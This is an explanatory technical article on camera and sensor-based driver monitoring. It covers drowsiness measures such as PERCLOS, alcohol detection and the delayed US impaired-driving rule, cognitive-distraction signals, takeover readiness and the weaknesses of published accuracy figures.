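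Now suppose that glare hid the driver's eyes from the camera for ten seconds of that minute, and that all the closures fell in the other fifty. The denominator drops to 1,500 frames and PERCLOS rises to 14.2%. With an alarm threshold of 12%, the driver gets a warning in this case but not in the first. If the software left the frames with hidden eyes in the denominator, glare would make drivers look more awake than they are.

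PERCLOS became popular because, in laboratory studies in the 1990s, it tracked the lapses of sleep-deprived people on a reaction-time test. It is also easy to explain and takes little computation. But eyelids can cover part of the eye for reasons other than drowsiness. The upper lid drops when a driver looks down at a phone or the instrument panel, and people squint in bright sun. Some people's lids naturally cover more of the eye, which is one reason to audit these systems for bias.

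Averaging over a minute also hides how long each closure lasts. A driver who closes both eyes for seven seconds and otherwise never blinks has a PERCLOS of 11.7%, almost the same as the slow blinker above. At 70 mph, the car travels about 220 metres in those seven seconds. A system should therefore also track the longest single closure.

### Blinks, microsleeps, yawns and nods

An alert person's blink typically lasts 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. As people get sleepier, their eyelids tend to reopen more slowly, and blinks longer than 0.5 seconds become more common. Blink duration can therefore change before PERCLOS has risen much, but measuring it requires a good frame rate. At 30 frames a second, frames are 33 milliseconds apart, so software can easily tell a blink of 0.2 seconds from one of 0.5, but not one of 0.20 from one of 0.22.

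A microsleep is a lapse into sleep that lasts from about one second to about fifteen. The eyes usually close, but software that counts closures may miss a driver whose eyes stay half open. Yawning is a weaker sign, because bored people yawn too, and singing or talking can resemble a yawn in a single frame. Head nodding, in which the neck muscles relax and the head sinks and then jerks back up, is more specific. But it tends to come late, when the driver is already falling asleep.

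Older detectors set a fixed threshold for each sign of drowsiness, such as steering, yawning or eye opening. *A review on AI-driven drowsiness detection systems using deep-learning* (2026) lists poor reliability, sensitivity to lighting and trouble generalising to new conditions among the problems with these thresholds. A neural network can instead learn which combinations and sequences of signs matter.

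A recurrent network processes the frames one at a time and carries a summary of what it has processed so far. At each step it combines the new frame with the old summary to produce a new one:

summary now = f(current frame, previous summary)

A recurrent network keeps a summary of earlier frames, so its output for a half-closed eye can depend on whether the driver's blinks were quick or slow over the previous two minutes. Simple recurrent networks lose old information quickly. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) addresses this with learned gates that control how much of the summary to keep, overwrite and pass on.

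A three-dimensional convolution over 16 frames covers about half a second, which is long enough to capture eyelid speed but too short to capture a trend over ten minutes. Engineers can feed the convolutions' descriptions of each blink into a recurrent network, which tracks how the blinks change.

A transformer can link a yawn directly to a nod forty seconds later, without passing the information through each frame between them, but this takes more computing power. Comparing each of the 1,800 frames in a minute of video with every frame takes 3.24 million comparisons, against 3,600 if the system first condenses each second into one item. The condensing step has to preserve blink duration, which is the most useful clue.

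### Acted sleepiness and real sleepiness

*Drowsiness Detection in Drivers*, a review of 81 studies, found a median accuracy above 95% in both simulated and real driving. It also found that many of the studies lacked diverse participants and robust validation. How meaningful the accuracy scores are depends largely on whether any of the drivers in the data were actually sleepy.

*Real-Time Drivers' Drowsiness Detection and Analysis through Deep Learning* (Zaman, Chatterjee and Sharma, 2025) took its main data from recordings of 36 people who sat on a chair and played a basic driving game with a toy-like wheel and pedals. They were told to yawn, blink slowly, pretend to fall asleep or laugh. A small convolutional network sorted single images from these recordings into "drowsy" and "not drowsy". It made 48 mistakes on 13,312 test images, an accuracy of 99.6%.

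That result is weak evidence about tired drivers. The labels record whether people were told to act sleepy, and people who act sleepy show obvious signs such as a wide yawn, while a really sleepy driver is usually trying to stay awake. The network also judged each image alone, so it could not measure the length of a blink. Even so, it beat the results of 85% to 96% that Zaman and colleagues list for earlier networks on the same collection, including a recurrent one at 92%, probably because its test was easier. The collection has 66,521 images of 36 people, or roughly 1,800 per person, many of them nearly identical, and Zaman and colleagues do not mention testing the network on people whose images were kept out of training.

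Quddus and colleagues (2021) had 38 people drive in a simulator while a camera filmed their eyes. EEG recordings made at the same time provided the drowsiness labels. An LSTM that received the eye images as plain lists of numbers was right about 82% of the time. A version that used convolutions to preserve the layout of the image reached 95% to 97%. This is much better evidence than results from acted yawns, because the labels came from brain activity and did not depend on the face.

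Ghoddoosian, Galib and Athitsos (2019), in *A Realistic Dataset and Baseline Temporal Model for Early Drowsiness Detection*, asked 60 people to film themselves with their own phones or webcams when they felt alert, slightly sleepy and very sleepy, using descriptions from the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) as a guide. Nobody was driving. An LSTM that tracked blink sequences identified the correct state in about 65% of the videos. Human judges were right about 58% of the time, which suggests that mild sleepiness is often hard to see in a person's face.

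The largest of these studies, *Driver sleepiness detection with deep neural networks using electrophysiological data* (Hultman, Johansson and colleagues, 2021), pooled 12 Swedish experiments in which 269 drivers drove by day and by night on public roads or in a moving simulator. Electrodes recorded their brain activity and eye movements, and the drivers rated their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS). The network distinguished alert stretches (KSS of 6 or below) from sleepy ones (8 or 9) with 82.6% accuracy in drivers it had not been trained on.

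| Study | People | Setting | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaman and colleagues | 36 | Driving game, acted | Instruction to the actor | 99.6% |
| Quddus and colleagues | 38 | Simulator | EEG | 95–97% |
| Ghoddoosian and colleagues | 60 | Own phone or webcam, not driving | KSS | About 65%, three classes |
| Hultman and colleagues | 269 | Real roads and simulator | KSS | 82.6% |

The scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks and sensors differ, but those based on self-rated sleepiness are far lower than the one based on acted sleepiness. Even the 82.6% is somewhat inflated, because it excludes the borderline rating of 7, where a warning might help most. Eye signals were more useful to the Swedish network than brain signals, which is encouraging for cameras because they can film blinks but not brain waves.

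If a camera study with this design recorded alert drives by day and sleepy drives by night, the network could learn to detect darkness instead of sleepiness and still appear accurate.

### Why steering stops being a clue

Carmakers sold drowsiness warnings long before cabin cameras were common. Deans and colleagues explain that most of these systems use the steering-angle sensor that a car already has for its stability control. Software counts how often the wheel stays still slightly too long and then turns sharply, and often adds the time of day and the length of the drive to improve its estimate. Volvo's Driver Alert, the first such system in a production car, instead used a forward-facing camera to track changes in lane position.

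Like the Fords' drowsiness alert, both methods work only while the driver is steering. Lane centring corrects any drift within a fraction of a second, whether or not the driver is awake, so the steering data may look like those of an unusually alert driver. Detection software that stays on during lane centring could therefore classify a sleeping driver as alert.

The car can still use the time of day and the length of the drive, but these only show when a typical driver would be tired. The EU requires drowsiness warnings in new cars and still lets carmakers base them on steering. When the car steers itself, however, the driver's eyelids and head provide the best evidence of drowsiness that a production car can collect.

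### What alcohol does to the eyes

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, counts 12,429 people killed in the US in 2023 in crashes where at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 grams per decilitre or more, the legal limit in most states. That was about 30% of all road deaths. Alcohol impairment is still a problem in partly automated cars because someone has to supervise them, and the driver in the Philadelphia crash that the NTSB investigated was intoxicated.

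Drinking slows the quick jumps that the eyes make between targets and makes smooth tracking of a moving object jerky. Drinkers also tend to look at fewer places for longer, and their eyelids droop. Police officers test for one of these effects at the roadside by asking a driver to follow a pen and watching for jerking at the edge of the gaze. Detecting these eye movements with a cabin camera is harder because a jump lasts perhaps 50 milliseconds, or one or two frames at 30 frames a second, and the driver has no set target to follow. Drooping lids and slow blinks also occur in tired drivers, so the software may detect a problem without identifying its cause.

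Lee, Fiorentino and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the Feasibility of Vehicle-Based Sensors to Detect Alcohol Impairment*, had 108 people drive in a simulator while sober and at blood alcohol concentrations of 0.05 and 0.10. Algorithms that relied largely on steering, speed and lane position detected impairment with an accuracy of 73% to 86%, about as well as police roadside tests. The drivers were controlling the car themselves, so most of these signals would disappear under partial automation.

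In *Leveraging Driver Vehicle and Environment Interaction*, Koch, Maritsch and colleagues (2023) used a driver monitoring camera to detect alcohol. They gave alcohol to participants in a 30-person simulator study and trained a model on their eye and head movements. They measured its performance by the area under the curve, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen drive after drinking than to a randomly chosen sober one. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. The model scored 0.88 for detecting any alcohol and 0.79 for detecting more than 0.05 grams per decilitre.

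The lower score matters more in practice, because a legal limit has to be set at some concentration, and drivers just below it behave almost exactly like drivers just above it. A score of 0.79 could justify having the car monitor the driver more closely and give earlier warnings, but not preventing the car from starting.

### Breath and touch sensors

A chemical sensor measures alcohol directly rather than inferring impairment from behaviour. NHTSA and a car industry body, the Automotive Coalition for Traffic Safety, have worked on two types of sensor since 2008 in a programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety.

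The breath sensor draws in cabin air and shines infrared light through it to measure alcohol and carbon dioxide, which absorb different wavelengths. Exhaled breath contains far more carbon dioxide than fresh air does, so the carbon dioxide reading shows how diluted the sample is, and the software uses this to calculate the alcohol concentration in the driver's breath. When a sober driver is carrying drunk passengers, it is difficult to tell whose breath the sensor has measured. The touch sensor shines near-infrared light into a fingertip, for instance on the start button, and estimates alcohol from the light that returns from the tissue. This reading is easier to tie to the driver, but a glove or a brief touch can spoil it.

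Either alcohol sensor could work before the car moves, when preventing it from starting is a fairly safe response. A camera that relies on driving behaviour needs some driving first. Alcohol sensors don't detect impairment from other drugs or from being awake for 24 hours, and a check before the trip would miss a driver who starts drinking after setting off.

NHTSA reports that no production car can passively (without any deliberate action by the driver) measure whether a driver is over the alcohol limit. The mouthpieces that courts order for convicted drink-drivers do not qualify as passive. Several US states run test vehicles with a sensor, but the driver must breathe towards it. Most camera systems in cars are designed to detect drowsiness, inattention and sudden sickness, and NHTSA had identified only one announced effort to bring camera-based alcohol detection to production vehicles.

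### The overdue US rule

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, which became law in November 2021, gave the US government three years to require impaired-driving prevention technology in new passenger vehicles. The technology must passively detect impaired driving, a blood alcohol concentration at or above the legal limit, or both, and then prevent or limit the car's operation. NHTSA asked for public comments in January 2024 and received more than 3,000. It missed the November 2024 deadline. The law allows an extension of up to three years, but the agency's February 2026 report to Congress gives no date for a rule.

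NHTSA's main reason is accuracy. Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, and the agency warns that even a system that is right 99.9% of the time could make millions to tens of millions of mistakes. Multiplying the trips by a 0.1% error rate gives a higher figure of 227 million, more than the 127 million episodes of drunk driving that health officials estimated for 2020. NHTSA knows of no technology claimed to come close to 99.9% accuracy.

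Testing is another obstacle. A US safety standard must be objective enough for a carmaker to know in advance whether a car will pass. For breath sensors, NHTSA has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk person's breath. Nobody has an equivalent device for testing cameras, which would have to repeatably imitate a drunk driver's eye and eyelid movements. The agency also has to decide what a car should do if it detects impairment while it is being driven, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

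Congress has since argued over whether to have a rule. Opponents call the technology a "kill switch". In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against an amendment to block funding for the rule, as Molina (2026) reported in *Killswitch Engage*. In June, however, the House Appropriations Committee adopted a similar amendment by 33 votes to 26, according to Breitbart News' *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*. The amendment would deny money for the rule and say only that the transport secretary "may study" the technology. The committee then passed the whole spending bill by 34 to 27, but it still faced further stages in the House, as Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026) reported.

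The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) points out that the law does not authorise anyone to shut a car down remotely or collect the driver's data. It also cites an estimate by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that the measure would save more than 10,000 lives a year once fully in force. That estimate depends on working technology, which does not yet exist. Fix (2026) noted in *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE*, a column critical of the mandate, that NHTSA had neither issued nor formally proposed a rule by late October 2026.

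### Drivers who do not respond

A driver who has fainted, had a seizure or fallen deeply asleep cannot take over, whatever the warning. In principle, a camera can look for signs that separate sleep, sudden illness and distraction. Sleep usually builds up over minutes of slow blinks and nods. A sudden illness may come with no build-up, and the driver may slump sideways or go rigid. A distracted driver normally sits upright with open eyes and keeps moving. These signs are only tendencies, since people can faint with their eyes open, and a driver bending down to find a dropped phone can look as if they have collapsed. Recordings of real strokes at the wheel are also rare, so a network would have to learn mostly from actors, with the same weakness as acted sleepiness.

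A car can respond to an inattentive driver without diagnosing the cause, by giving alerts that get stronger until the driver responds. A distracted driver will probably look up at the first chime, while a sleeping driver may need a loud alarm or a jolt of the brakes. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car can slow down, switch on the hazard lights and stop. The correct action is much the same whether the driver is asleep or having a heart attack. The Ford system escalates its alerts for this reason.

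Level 3 cars check more formally that the driver can respond, because the driver may be watching a film and have no reason to face the road. Deans and colleagues say the car must check that the person is in the driver's seat, awake and responsive. Under UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without supervision, the driver counts as available only if at least two separate signs have confirmed it in the past 30 seconds. A blink, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls can each serve as a sign. If the signs are missing, the car warns the driver and, within 15 seconds, tells them to take over. It must then wait at least 10 seconds before it starts bringing itself to a stop.

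In the slowest case, nearly a minute can pass between the driver's last sign of activity and the start of the stop. At 70 mph, the car would travel about 1.7 kilometres in that time. Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 2 car is not supposed to drive that distance unsupervised, because it may fail to react to a stopped lorry. It therefore needs to detect an unresponsive driver much sooner, even though this means more false alarms.

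Where the car stops also matters. Stopping in the lane is simplest, because the car only has to brake and hold its course, but it leaves an unconscious person in the path of fast traffic. Reaching the hard shoulder means changing lanes without a driver to check for other vehicles, so the car needs sensors facing sideways and backwards, and some roads have no shoulder. An automatic emergency call is useful in both cases, and it is the one step where telling illness from sleep would clearly help, because the operator could send an ambulance at once.

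Another limitation of testing responsiveness is that it shows only that the driver reacted. A sleepy driver who wakes at the alarm passes the test but may be asleep again three minutes later, and a drunk driver can pass every time. The system therefore has to record earlier alarms and respond differently to the third in ten minutes than to the first, for example by keeping the automation off until the driver has stopped for a rest.

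## Estimating cognitive distraction, workload and readiness to take over

Cognitive distraction has no single visible sign. Sleepiness tends to lower the eyelids, but a driver who is thinking about an argument can sit upright with both eyes on the road and look just like one who is concentrating. Researchers therefore measure small changes in gaze, heartbeat, sweating and posture, and train neural networks to find patterns in them.

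It is also unclear how dangerous cognitive distraction is. *Let Complexity Bring Clarity* (Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues, 2022) reviews mixed evidence. Drivers doing a demanding mental task respond more slowly to artificial signals and process less of what they see. But they seem to react as quickly as other drivers when the car ahead brakes unexpectedly, and several studies of everyday driving found no increase in crashes or near-crashes among drivers talking on the phone.

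The cognitive control hypothesis could explain this mixture. It holds that thinking about something else impairs the parts of driving that need deliberate thought, such as adapting to a road sign, but spares well-practised habits such as normal lane-keeping. Supervising a partly automated car probably needs deliberate thought, because drivers must judge what the car is about to do and most have had little practice at supervising one. The hypothesis is not settled, though. A mental task worsened lane-keeping in one experiment with gusty crosswinds and improved it in another.

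### Inducing cognitive distraction

Experimenters usually induce cognitive distraction by having drivers hold a conversation, do mental arithmetic or perform a memory task. A common choice is the n-back task, in which the driver hears a series of numbers and responds when one matches the number *n* places earlier. In the 2-back version, a driver who hears "4, 7, 4" should respond to the second 4. According to *BlurDriving* (2026), a virtual-reality driving study, the task is popular because experimenters can easily adjust its difficulty and because it needs only hearing and a spoken answer or a button press, so it barely interferes with looking and steering.

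The resulting label records the task the experimenter gave, which may differ from what the driver was thinking about. Nilsson and colleagues distinguish cognitive demand, what the task requires of the driver, from cognitive load, the driver's mental response. A driver who gives up on a hard 2-back task has a light load but keeps the "high load" label. Another driver may worry about a parking fine during the task-free part of the experiment, which is still labelled "no load".

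Conversation is more realistic than a memory task but harder to standardise, and it may demand very little mental effort. Nilsson and colleagues cite tests on real roads in which drivers' pupils widened during mental tasks but not during simple conversation.

### Signals from the eyes, body and brain

| Signal | Usual change under mental load | Measuring it in a car | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|---|
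| Gaze dispersion (how widely the gaze moves around) | Narrows towards the road ahead | Cabin camera | Traffic, bends, a hazard ahead |
| Pupil size | Widens | Cabin camera, but unreliable in changing light | Light, sleepiness, emotion |
| Heart rate | Rises | Wristband, steering-wheel sensor or camera | Exertion, heat, stress |
| Heart-rate variability | Falls | As for heart rate, but needs a cleaner signal | Breathing, posture, caffeine, medication |
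| Skin conductance | Rises | Wristband or finger electrodes | Heat, movement, emotion |
| Breathing rate | Rises | Chest strap in experiments | Talking, exertion, emotion |
| Brain activity | Some rhythms strengthen or weaken | Sensors on the head, so mainly for research | Muscle movement, fatigue |

The pupil widens with mental effort because its size closely follows activity in the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem area that helps control alertness. But it responds far more strongly to light. In *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*, Lohani, Payne and Strayer (2019) therefore rate pupil size as highly useful in the laboratory but much less useful on the road, where sun and shade keep changing it.

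Two branches of the nervous system control the heart. The sympathetic branch prepares the body for action and speeds the heart up, while the parasympathetic branch supports rest and slows it down. A healthy heart at rest also beats slightly unevenly, partly because it speeds up as the person breathes in and slows as they breathe out. Mental load tends to make the beat faster and more even. A common measure of the unevenness is RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences:

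RMSSD = √(average of the squared differences between neighbouring beat intervals)

Suppose four successive intervals between heartbeats last 900, 940, 910 and 950 milliseconds. The differences are 40, −30 and 40, and their squares average about 1,367. RMSSD is the square root of that average, about 37 milliseconds.

Skin conductance rises when sweat, which conducts electricity, fills the ducts of the skin. Only the sympathetic branch of the nervous system controls sweating, so skin conductance measures arousal fairly directly, but it responds one to three seconds after an event and barely changes in some people. Brain activity is the signal most closely tied to thought, but it is the least convenient to measure. Electrodes on the scalp can record theta waves, a slow rhythm that often strengthens when a person has to concentrate. Optical sensors can shine near-infrared light into the head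 to measure blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain.

Nilsson and colleagues measured most of these signals in 63 men who drove on a simulated rural road, sometimes while doing a 1-back or 2-back task. Average heart rate was 65 beats a minute without a task, 67 with the 1-back and 69 with the 2-back. The average rose with task difficulty, but individual readings had a standard deviation of about 10 beats, even though the researchers had tried to reduce variation by choosing similar drivers, all healthy men aged 35 to 51. If the readings follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the no-task and 2-back averages would classify only about 58% of them correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

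Average breathing rate rose from 17 breaths a minute without a task to 19 with either task. The two tasks differed by only about 0.1 breaths a minute on average, although this difference was statistically significant. Pupils were nearly half a millimetre wider during the 2-back than without a task. The tasks had no significant effect on theta waves, although other driving studies have found one.

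Researchers disagree about which signal best measures workload. *Detection-Response Task*, a review, describes work in which heart rate responded even to an easy task, while heart-rate variability responded only to harder ones, but it notes that other researchers prefer variability. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* finds no signal that is clearly best.

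Lohani and colleagues consider heart rate and skin conductance the most practical bodily signals to measure on the road. A light sensor in a steering wheel or wristband can detect the pulse, and a camera can pick up the slight colour change in the forehead with each beat. These sensors match chest electrodes well when people are at rest but less well under stress, when accurate readings would be most useful. A steering-wheel sensor is also of little use in hands-free mode.

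A car would also have to allow for other influences on these signals. *No Difference in Arousal or Cognitive Demands*, an on-road study of partial automation, lists bad traffic, irregular heartbeats, psychotropic medication, talking, smoking and caffeine among the influences on heart-rate variability. A driver who has just run to the car on a hot day while drinking coffee could have a heartbeat similar to that of someone doing a difficult mental task.

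### Relating gaze to the scene

*EyeCue* (Zhang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) looks for cognitive distraction in how a driver's gaze relates to the scene, without using bodily sensors. Gaze coordinates alone cannot show whether a driver is distracted, because a driver who stares at a red traffic light while waiting for it to change is attentive, but one who stares at a parked car while driving past it may not be.

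EyeCue uses a video of the road and the driver's gaze position in each frame. Each clip has 16 frames and lasts about half a second at 30 frames a second. A video transformer summarises the scene, and a smaller one summarises the path of the gaze. A third component picks out the image patch the driver was looking at in each frame. It then relates the gaze path to the contents of those patches using cross-attention, which calculates how strongly each item in one set should draw on each item in another. The network combines the outputs of all three components and classifies the driver as distracted or attentive.

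To train EyeCue, Zhang and colleagues combined four existing driving datasets into 3,662 clips, 809 of which were labelled "distracted". On a test set with equal numbers of each label, EyeCue classified 74.4% of clips correctly. It identified 167 of the 242 distracted clips, or 69%. When the researchers left one dataset out of training and tested EyeCue on it, accuracy was between 60% and 68%.

An ordinary video network without EyeCue's gaze components scored 66.8%, achieving about two-thirds of EyeCue's improvement over guessing. Some kinds of road scene must therefore occur with the "distracted" label often enough to help a network predict it.

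A bigger problem is that the labels depend on what the driver is looking at. One collection came with expert labels, and annotators labelled the other three using a written protocol based on it. For a driver going straight ahead in a city, a look at the road, the car in front or a road sign counted as attentive, and a look at an advertisement or a building counted as distracted. Two annotators agreed on more than 98% of the clips, which shows that the rule is easy to apply. But a driver who looks at the car in front while thinking about something else would count as attentive.

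The way Zhang and colleagues chose clips for annotation may make this worse. Annotators reviewed clips in which the gaze pattern differed strongly from the video's average. Mental load tends to concentrate gaze on the road ahead, where drivers look most of the time anyway, so this filter could remove many clips of drivers who were lost in thought.

EyeCue is better described as a detector of looks at irrelevant things. That is still useful, because a system based on gaze zones would count a look through the windshield at a roadside advertisement as "eyes on road". But it would be difficult to run in a car. It took 0.4 seconds per clip on an NVIDIA L40S, a powerful data-centre processor, and its gaze data came from trackers accurate to within half a degree, far better than most cabin cameras.

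### Learning one driver's normal state

People differ so much in their resting heart rate, sweating and responses to effort that a model may work better if it is trained on one person's data. A wristband study by Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues found a large gap between personal and general models. The researchers staged 16 scenarios on public highways, varying whether the driver looked at the road, held the wheel or faced an unexpected event. Some scenarios included periods of deliberate inattention. A co-pilot watched the traffic and directed each scenario.

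The researchers turned each signal into a recurrence plot, an image that shows how similar the signal is at every pair of moments. A 30-second window sampled four times a second has 120 readings, so the image has 120 rows and 120 columns. The pixel in row 10 and column 50 shows how much reading 10 differs from reading 50. A steady rhythm produces a regular texture. A pretrained image network converted each of the seven images into 2,048 numbers. The software then compressed the combined 14,336 numbers to 100, which a small classifier used to estimate the driver's level of awareness.

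A model trained on one man and tested on another was right only 41% to 64% of the time. Adding the other men's data to a man's own training data lowered accuracy for him by roughly 5 to 12 percentage points. General models recognised 96% of the lowest-awareness windows for one driver and 49% for another, so a carmaker could not correct them with a single adjustment to the threshold.

Arm movement, like the overlap between training and test windows, may have raised the personal scores. The wristband records movement, and drivers had their hands on the wheel in some scenarios but not in others, so a network could partly distinguish the scenarios by the position of the driver's arm. However, the difficulty with new people is real, and it also occurs with other sensors. *A comparative and critical study of EEGNet for fNIRS-driven cognitive load classification* (2026), which used optical brain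 sensors, found that performance declined substantially on people outside the training set.

Personalisation brings its own problems. A new driver has no history, a shared car has several drivers, and the system has to store sensitive data about each of them. Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with a general model and adapting it as data accumulate. The system could then learn what is normal for its driver, but it could rarely identify which unusual moments were inattentive, because nobody labels data from everyday driving. If the driver is habitually tired, the system could also learn to treat tiredness as normal.

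### Combining cameras to judge readiness

Takeover readiness is how quickly and well a driver could resume control at a given moment. It depends on the body as well as the mind, since a driver holding a tablet in both hands has to put it down before steering. *Driver-Net* (Rezaei and Azarmi, 2025) therefore used three cameras. One faced the driver, one filmed the hands from over the driver's shoulder, and one filmed the whole body from the passenger side.

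Driver-Net processes the last 1.6 seconds of video in two ways. One part applies a 3D convolutional network to the three videos and combines the views. The other extracts head angles, hand positions and body joints, and tracks them over time with a recurrent network. The system then combines the two results to classify the driver as "ready" or "not ready".

Engineers can fuse signals at different stages. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed signals before the main network, so the network can learn combinations such as a fixed stare with a rising heart rate. However, the signals must line up in time, and one faulty sensor can spoil the whole input. Late fusion uses a separate model for each sensor and combines only the models' final estimates, for example by averaging them. It works better when a sensor is missing but cannot learn detailed combinations. Driver-Net fuses the signals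 midway, after processing each source separately.

Attention-based fusion calculates a weight for each source at each moment, so a blocked camera could count for less. Because it has more to learn than a fixed rule, it can overfit, or learn quirks of the training data that do not hold elsewhere. Rezaei and Azarmi compared it with two simpler methods. In their best design, joining the two sets of features end to end gave 95.1% accuracy in 62 milliseconds, attention gave 93.2% in 37 milliseconds, and adding the features together gave 91.2% in 24 milliseconds. When they merged the camera views by averaging instead, attention was best and joining was worst, so the results do not favour one method in general.

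This system was much more accurate when it combined sources. Hand position alone gave 69% accuracy, body pose 71% and head angles 43%, while all three together gave 87%. Adding sensors does not always help this much. *Combining and comparing EEG, peripheral physiology and eye-related measures* cites a study in which adding heart and blink data to brain recordings improved workload classification only marginally.

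Driver-Net's data came from 30 drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds. By Rezaei and Azarmi's counts, about 90% of the test videos were labelled "not ready", so a program that always gave that answer would have scored about 90%. Their cross-validation is more informative because it rotated the test set through the whole collection, in which 60% of the videos were "not ready". Average accuracy was 95.4%. However, they do not mention separating the training and test videos by driver, so the network may have trained on other clips of the people it was tested on.

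The accuracy figure also measures agreement with human opinion, because two reviewers watched each recording and judged whether the driver looked ready about two seconds after a request to take over. A driver with both hands on the wheel may look ready without having noticed that the lane ahead is closed. A better label would be how soon the driver braked or steered and whether they avoided the hazard. Rezaei and Azarmi describe an earlier system, DeepTake, that predicts the timing and quality of a takeover, but it depends partly on wearable sensors.

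### Letting the system abstain

A classifier normally gives an answer even when the evidence is poor, unless it is allowed to abstain. Abstention makes sense when some errors are worse than others, and overlooking an overloaded driver is usually worse than checking on one who is fine.

*Risk-Aware Selective Multimodal Driver Monitoring with Driver-State World Modeling* (Qiu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a small network combines cabin video with heart rate and skin conductance, and classifies the demand on the driver as low or high in about 3 milliseconds. A second model, called the gate, estimates how reliable that answer is from, among other things, the network's confidence, the quality of the bodily signals, and any disagreement between the combined estimate and one based on video alone. If the estimated reliability is too low, the system normally withholds its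 answer and triggers a cautious response. It can also consult a large vision-language model, but that took 8.6 seconds per sample and was less accurate than the small network.

The researchers tested the system on simulator recordings and measured how often it misclassified high demand as low. The rate fell from 17.4% without the gate to 5.3% with it. Part of the drop comes from answering less often, so they compared the gate with other ways of withholding the same share of answers, about 16%. Random abstention left 14.7% of high-demand cases misclassified and a simple confidence threshold left 10.3%, so the gate was better than either at selecting which answers to withhold.

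But the gate did not help the system recognise more high-demand cases. Out of 1,000 such cases, the network alone would miss about 174. With the gate, the system would miss about 53 and abstain on another 127, leaving 180 without a correct answer. Abstention makes the driver safer only if the car does something useful when the system is unsure. If the car warns the driver every time, some of the extra warnings will come when demand is low.

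Qiu and colleagues also added a driver-state world model, a network that predicts how its internal summary of the driver will change over the next few steps and whether the fast classifier is about to make a mistake. In one comparison, it reduced misclassified high-demand cases from 7.2% to 5.1% but raised the total without a correct answer from 11.0% to 11.4%. It did worse than the simpler gate on both measures in a stricter test that focused on the hardest combinations of person and scenario.

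### From task condition to cognitive distraction

A network that can reliably tell from the pupils and heartbeat that a driver is doing a 2-back task is not necessarily detecting cognitive distraction, because the task may also make the driver press buttons, speak, or feel nervous about being tested. Nilsson and colleagues describe research in which pilots' heart rates rose during demanding parts of real flights but not simulated ones, which suggests that heart rate partly reflects stress about physical danger.

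A model can also infer the workload condition from the driving situation. *Driving-Context Classification from Wearable Physiological and Motion Signals During Real-World Driving* notes that researchers rarely separate the effects of workload from those of road and driving context. Qiu and colleagues checked for this problem in their own data, where the label depended heavily on the scenario. Their network had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on low and high demand) of 91.0%, while a program given only the scenario scored 90.9%. Combining the two gave 92.4%, so the network had learned only a little about individual moments. Shifting the heart and skin readings in time hardly changed the network's F1 score, which suggests that these readings mainly reflected the general situation.

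Memory tasks increase mental workload, which tends to raise the heart rate and widen the pupils. A driver who is bored while supervising a partly automated car, and whose mind has wandered, may show the opposite pattern, because low arousal slows the heart and shrinks the pupils. A network trained only on memory tasks could therefore mistake this driver's inattention for relaxation.

Nilsson and colleagues accept that no single signal identifies cognitive load, but argue that several signals measured under several conditions can narrow down the possible explanations. In their experiment, heart rate rose during n-back memory tasks, but the rise shrank as drivers repeated them. The effects on pupil size and heart-rate variability persisted, so the researchers concluded that stress had faded while effort remained high. Heart rate alone would have suggested that the tasks had become easier. Pupils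 widened both during the memory tasks and as drivers approached a junction, but blinks became more frequent during the tasks and rarer near the junction. Measuring both pupil size and blinks could therefore help to distinguish mental effort from close visual attention.

This is good evidence against the claim that cognitive load can't be measured. It is less useful in a car, where a monitoring system has to assess one driver within seconds, because these patterns came from averages over dozens of people. The researchers also chose some of their comparison points near the junctions after looking at the data, so that part of the result needs to be replicated.

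Another reply is that an estimate of distraction could be useful without measuring thought, if it predicted when drivers would miss hazards or take over too late. To test this, researchers could train a network on memory tasks, then test it on conversation and daydreaming in drivers who were not in the training data. They could also add a control task with the same speech and button presses but almost nothing to remember.

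The published results for EyeCue, the wristband models, Driver-Net and the system with the gate include no test of this kind. Qiu and colleagues came closest by leaving each scenario out of training in turn. The F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.43, but the lower score is hard to interpret because several scenarios contained only one of the two labels.

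## Measuring accuracy on new drivers and the rate of false alarms

A carmaker trains a monitoring network on one group of people and sells it to another, so the network needs to be accurate on drivers who were not in the training data. Many published figures come from easier tests. Most also leave out how often the system would warn an attentive driver, which depends on both how good the network is and how rare the dangerous state is.

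### The main public datasets

Academic researchers mostly rely on a few shared collections of recordings. Drive&Act covers what people do with their hands and bodies in a car, and Lerch and colleagues count 12 broad and 34 detailed activities in it. *DMD* (Köse, Chao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Driver Monitoring Dataset, which also covers gaze, drowsiness and contact with the steering wheel. *A multimodal driver monitoring benchmark dataset for driver modeling* (Dargahi Nobari and Bertram, 2024) describes manD 1.0, whose simulated drives range from manual driving to Level 3 automation.

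Gül, Singh and Naik (2026) recorded drivers in six mental states in a simulator for the *MultiMental-IAS* dataset, and tested the same networks on drivers they had been trained on and on new ones. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected data from everyday driving with Level 2 systems for the *BATON* dataset.

| Dataset | People | Amount | Setting | Sensors | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive&Act | 15 | 12 hours | Controlled study | Colour, infrared and depth cameras | Activities |
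| DMD | 37 | 41 hours | Real car and simulator | Colour, infrared and depth cameras | Distraction, gaze, drowsiness, hands on wheel |
| manD 1.0 | 50 | Five scenarios | Simulator | Cameras, bodily signals, vehicle signals | Driver states induced by the scenario |
| MultiMental-IAS | 23 | 11.6 hours | Simulator | Camera, brain and pulse sensors, vehicle signals | Six induced states |
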